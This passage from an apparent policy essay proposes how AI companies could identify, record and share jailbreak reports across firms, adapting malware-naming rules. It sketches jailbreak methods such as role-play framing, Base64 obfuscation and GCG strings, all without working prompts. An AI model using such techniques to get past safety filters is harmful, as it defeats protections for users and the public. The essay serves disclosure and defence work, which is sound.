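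FLARE-AI turns one set of answers into a report for several organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* as a demo that so far delivers reports to only a few recipients. One connected organisation is CERT/CC, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. According to Carnegie Mellon University, which houses it, CERT/CC can arrange disclosure with the affected companies and issue CVE numbers.

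The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is the vaguest of the four. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to information sharing and early warning, but they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. That text lists nine countries and nine companies, whereas *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. Google and Meta belong to the Forum but did not sign the Paris Call, while Mistral signed it but is not one of the Forum's six members. Neither arrangement therefore includes both Google and Mistral, even if the same jailbreak works on both companies' models.

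In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Such testing can show that the same attack works on two companies' models, but this was a single exercise and did not create a continuing record of attacks.

### Shared scores for severity

Companies have made more public progress on rating jailbreaks than on identifying them. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could find it. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own rating system, modelled on the one for software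 flaws.

A severity score can't identify an attack, because the score can change while the attack stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have scored above zero in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it. Two companies could also score the same jailbreak differently because one has a more capable model. A shared record should therefore treat severity as an optional, dated assessment.

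### One jailbreak or two?

Suppose two companies each report a jailbreak that produces an insulting limerick about a real person. At company A, a user casts the model as the villain in a play and writes the request in Base64. A trained classifier counts 30 of 50 attempts as successful, and the company calls the attack Stage Villain. At company B, a user asks a different model to speak as a rude puppet and writes the request in plain English. A general language model, used as the judge, counts 12 of 50 attempts as successful, and the company calls the attack Punch.

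| Test of sameness | Result here | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Different | Splits attacks at every rewording |
| Meaning | Depends on the software | Merges attacks on one topic, splits one attack used on several |
| Construction | Different, because only one uses Base64 | Depends on how fine the categories are |
| Effect | Same | Merges every attack that gets the same result |

If companies matched attacks by exact text, they would count every limerick with a different victim as a new attack. Ignoring capital letters and extra spaces catches a few more copies but misses paraphrases. Comparing hashes has the same weakness, and two different hashes don't show whether the texts were similar.

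Software that compares texts by meaning might match Punch most closely with an ordinary request for an insulting limerick, which isn't an attack. The software also can't detect that Stage Villain asks for a limerick until someone decodes the Base64. Telling the software to ignore the topic may not be enough, because when Damianakis and Psounis did so, it failed to match the same technique across benchmarks. Two companies' collections might differ in style as much as those benchmarks do.

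Comparing how attacks are constructed is more promising. PIAtlas would label both attacks as scenario framing and only Stage Villain as obfuscation, so it would separate them whether or not the Base64 makes any difference. But its six broad classes would merge many other attacks, because they allow only 63 combinations and Iyer and colleagues' census has 2,521 groups of attacks. Narrower labels would separate more attacks, but people are less likely to agree on them.

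If companies match attacks by their effect, they will count any two jailbreaks that can produce the limerick as the same attack. They may also count one attack as two, since Stage Villain might fail on company B's model only because B has a filter that decodes Base64. Comparing the success rates of 60 and 24 per cent doesn't help either, because they come from different models and different judges.

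A more practical version of the effect test is to check whether the same fix stops both attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. If a filter trained on Stage Villain also stops Punch, the companies can treat them as one problem when fixing it. But a crude filter that blocked all role-play would also stop both, along with thousands of harmless requests, and would not show whether they were the same attack.

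### Adapting the rules for malware

None of these tests is enough on its own, so the companies need rules for deciding which differences count. CME had such rules for malware, and the companies can adapt four of them.

CME gave malware a new number for almost any difference in the code. For prompts, a difference should count only if it affects whether the attack works. An analyst can't reliably tell this by reading the prompt, but can test it by removing one part and running the attack again.

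Suppose company A rewrites Stage Villain without the Base64, and the plain version succeeds in 28 of 50 attempts, compared with 30 for the original. That result gives no sign that the Base64 matters on A's model, so the companies can provisionally treat Stage Villain and Punch as the same role-play attack. If the plain version had succeeded only 3 times, the Base64 would be essential to Stage Villain, and the attacks would be related but different.

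With 50 runs of each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect. Running each version 200 times would halve the margin. The result applies only to A's model, because B's model might refuse the plain version and comply with the encoded one.

Companies can follow CME and ignore attributes that vary at random. In a prompt, these are the parts an attacker changes each time, such as the victim's name. A single sample doesn't show which parts vary, so a company should share several samples or mark those parts.

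This rule doesn't work for GCG, because the random-looking string is the part that makes the attack work. Under another of Beck's guidelines, G12, a malware construction kit got its own number, and the functionally different programs made with it got further numbers. Companies could similarly give the GCG generator one identifier and treat the strings as samples of it, since numbering every string would be pointless.

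Common Malware Enumeration (CME) could ignore packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's file, because it doesn't change what the program does. Encoding or translating a prompt can change how a model responds. The model may refuse a request in plain English but obey it when it is encoded. Companies should therefore ignore an encoding only if the attack works about as well without it.

Guideline G8 required a tangible file before malware could get a CME number. The Slammer worm never existed as an ordinary file, so a CME number for it would have required a recording of the network traffic that carried it. The equivalent for a jailbreak is the full text of every message in the conversation. A screenshot of the model's answer is not enough, because nobody can rerun the attack from it.

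CME's members could classify a threat only as new or as a match for an existing one. AI companies would do better to allow "related" as a third answer, because many jailbreaks recombine familiar parts. In research that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite, combinations of simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of jailbreaks that worked on a wide range of harmful requests, in two of the four leading models tested. Marking these jailbreaks as related would show that they share a few techniques without hiding the differences that matter for defence.

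### The smallest useful record

To apply these rules, company B needs enough information to rerun company A's attack and interpret the result:

| Field | Company A's entry | Why company B needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Encrypted text with the variable parts marked, plus a hash | To compare and rerun the attack |
| Model and version | Model A 4.1, through the API | The attack may work on only some versions |
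| System settings | No system prompt or tools; input filter on | A filter may explain why an attack fails |
| Judge and result | Trained classifier, version 2: 30 of 50 | Another judge might have counted 12 |
| Date | 3 November 2026 | Models and filters change without notice |
| Local name | Stage Villain, A-0117 | To ask company A about it |
| Known aliases | Punch at company B: same, tested by A on 9 November | To avoid repeating the comparison |

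This is about as short as FLARE-AI's list of six required fields. Technique labels and severity scores are useful, but anyone who has the sample can add them later. A company that doesn't want to describe its filters in detail can state only whether they were on.

The aliases field should show who compared the attacks and how. Otherwise a guess that two names refer to the same attack can spread from one company's records to another's.

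### Matching without giving the attack away

Companies could look for matches before exchanging any text by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes computed from each sample. An exact hash is the safest kind, but anyone with a collection of public jailbreaks can still compute their hashes and see which ones appear in a company's records. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents outsiders from doing this, but not members who have the key.

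A fingerprint that can match similar texts has to preserve more information about them than one that matches only exact copies. If it lists the short strings in a prompt, someone can guess phrases and check whether the prompt contains them. If it is a list of numbers that represents meaning, software can often reconstruct much of a short text from it. A similarity fingerprint of a jailbreak that still works therefore needs nearly as much protection as the jailbreak itself.

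False matches also waste analysts' time. Suppose two companies each have 2,500 different attacks on file, which makes 6.25 million possible pairs. At most 2,500 of these can be true matches. If the software wrongly matches one pair in a thousand, it will produce about 6,250 false matches, and an analyst who spends ten minutes on each will need more than 1,000 hours. A stricter threshold would reduce this number but miss more paraphrases.

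It seems better to narrow the search with less sensitive information first. Company A could circulate only the kind of technique, the date and the affected model. If company B has something similar, the two companies' analysts can exchange encrypted samples, much as CME's members did, and run the tests themselves. This is slower than automatic matching, but fewer people see each attack.

### Reasons companies might refuse

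Working attacks can leak, and the risk grows with every company that receives them. Encryption protects a sample on its way to another company, but not from a careless employee there. Still, companies can hold back the most dangerous samples until they have a fix, and secrecy does little for many jailbreaks because people have already posted them online. Keeping every attack secret would also prevent companies from fixing jailbreaks they haven't heard about.

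Companies also compete, and a rival's sales team could use a list of successful attacks on a company's model. To address this, the Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets recipients use shared information only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards and testing models. A company still gains little by warning a rival about an attack it has already fixed in its own model, unless it expects warnings in return. Publishing how many warnings each member sends would put some pressure on those that only receive them.

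The legal worries are harder to dismiss. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. A record limited to the seven fields above contains no prices or product plans, so it should be easier to defend than a broad exchange. Liability is a separate concern because a dated report can show that a company knew about a flaw before someone used it to cause harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives companies a reason not to acknowledge reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company now called SpaceXAI evidence of a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

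The Forum recommends clearer legal protection for companies that share information, and warns that they will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report to regulators. Protecting the act of sharing seems reasonable, but protecting companies from all liability for a known flaw would go too far, because it would remove a reason to fix the flaw.

Small companies and outside researchers are the most likely to be left out when AI companies share information about attacks. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) puts the acceptance rate for jailbreak reports at 27 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but require them to sign confidentiality agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose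 model has the same weakness. The jailbreaks that most need a shared record may therefore be the hardest to share.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model shows that such strict terms are not essential. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, report it to other companies, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay researchers and covers only one kind of harm. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models, so smaller developers would benefit sooner than independent researchers.

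### A central registry or a crosswalk

Under a central registry, one organisation would decide which reports describe the same attack and give each attack a number. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would also rate severity, notify all the affected companies at once and publish statistics. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wants the US government to collect jailbreak reports centrally and meet monthly with AI companies. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies are planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027.

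As with vulnerability databases, a common list saves more work as more companies join, because each company maps its names to the list only once. But somebody has to compare the attacks, as CME's members did by hand, and rerun prompts on models that change every few weeks.

A crosswalk lets any two companies start immediately, and it lets a company circulate a warning under a local name before anyone has decided whether the attack is new. Matching individual records also avoids some problems with overlapping categories, because Company A can record that Stage Villain is the same attack as Punch even if the two companies disagree about what counts as a jailbreak.

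It is probably best to use a crosswalk for most attacks and a central number for the few that need one. An attack could qualify for a number once two companies have reproduced it and both need to fix it. Few attacks would then require difficult comparisons, and the companies would use the central number to coordinate a fix. They could take their time assigning it because the warning would already have gone out under a local name.

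Somebody would still have to run the registry and maintain the crosswalk. The Forum already has the legal agreements and secure channels, but its exchange covers only six companies. CERT/CC accepts reports from anyone and has coordinated fixes between competitors for decades, so it may be the better choice if AI companies will send it their samples.
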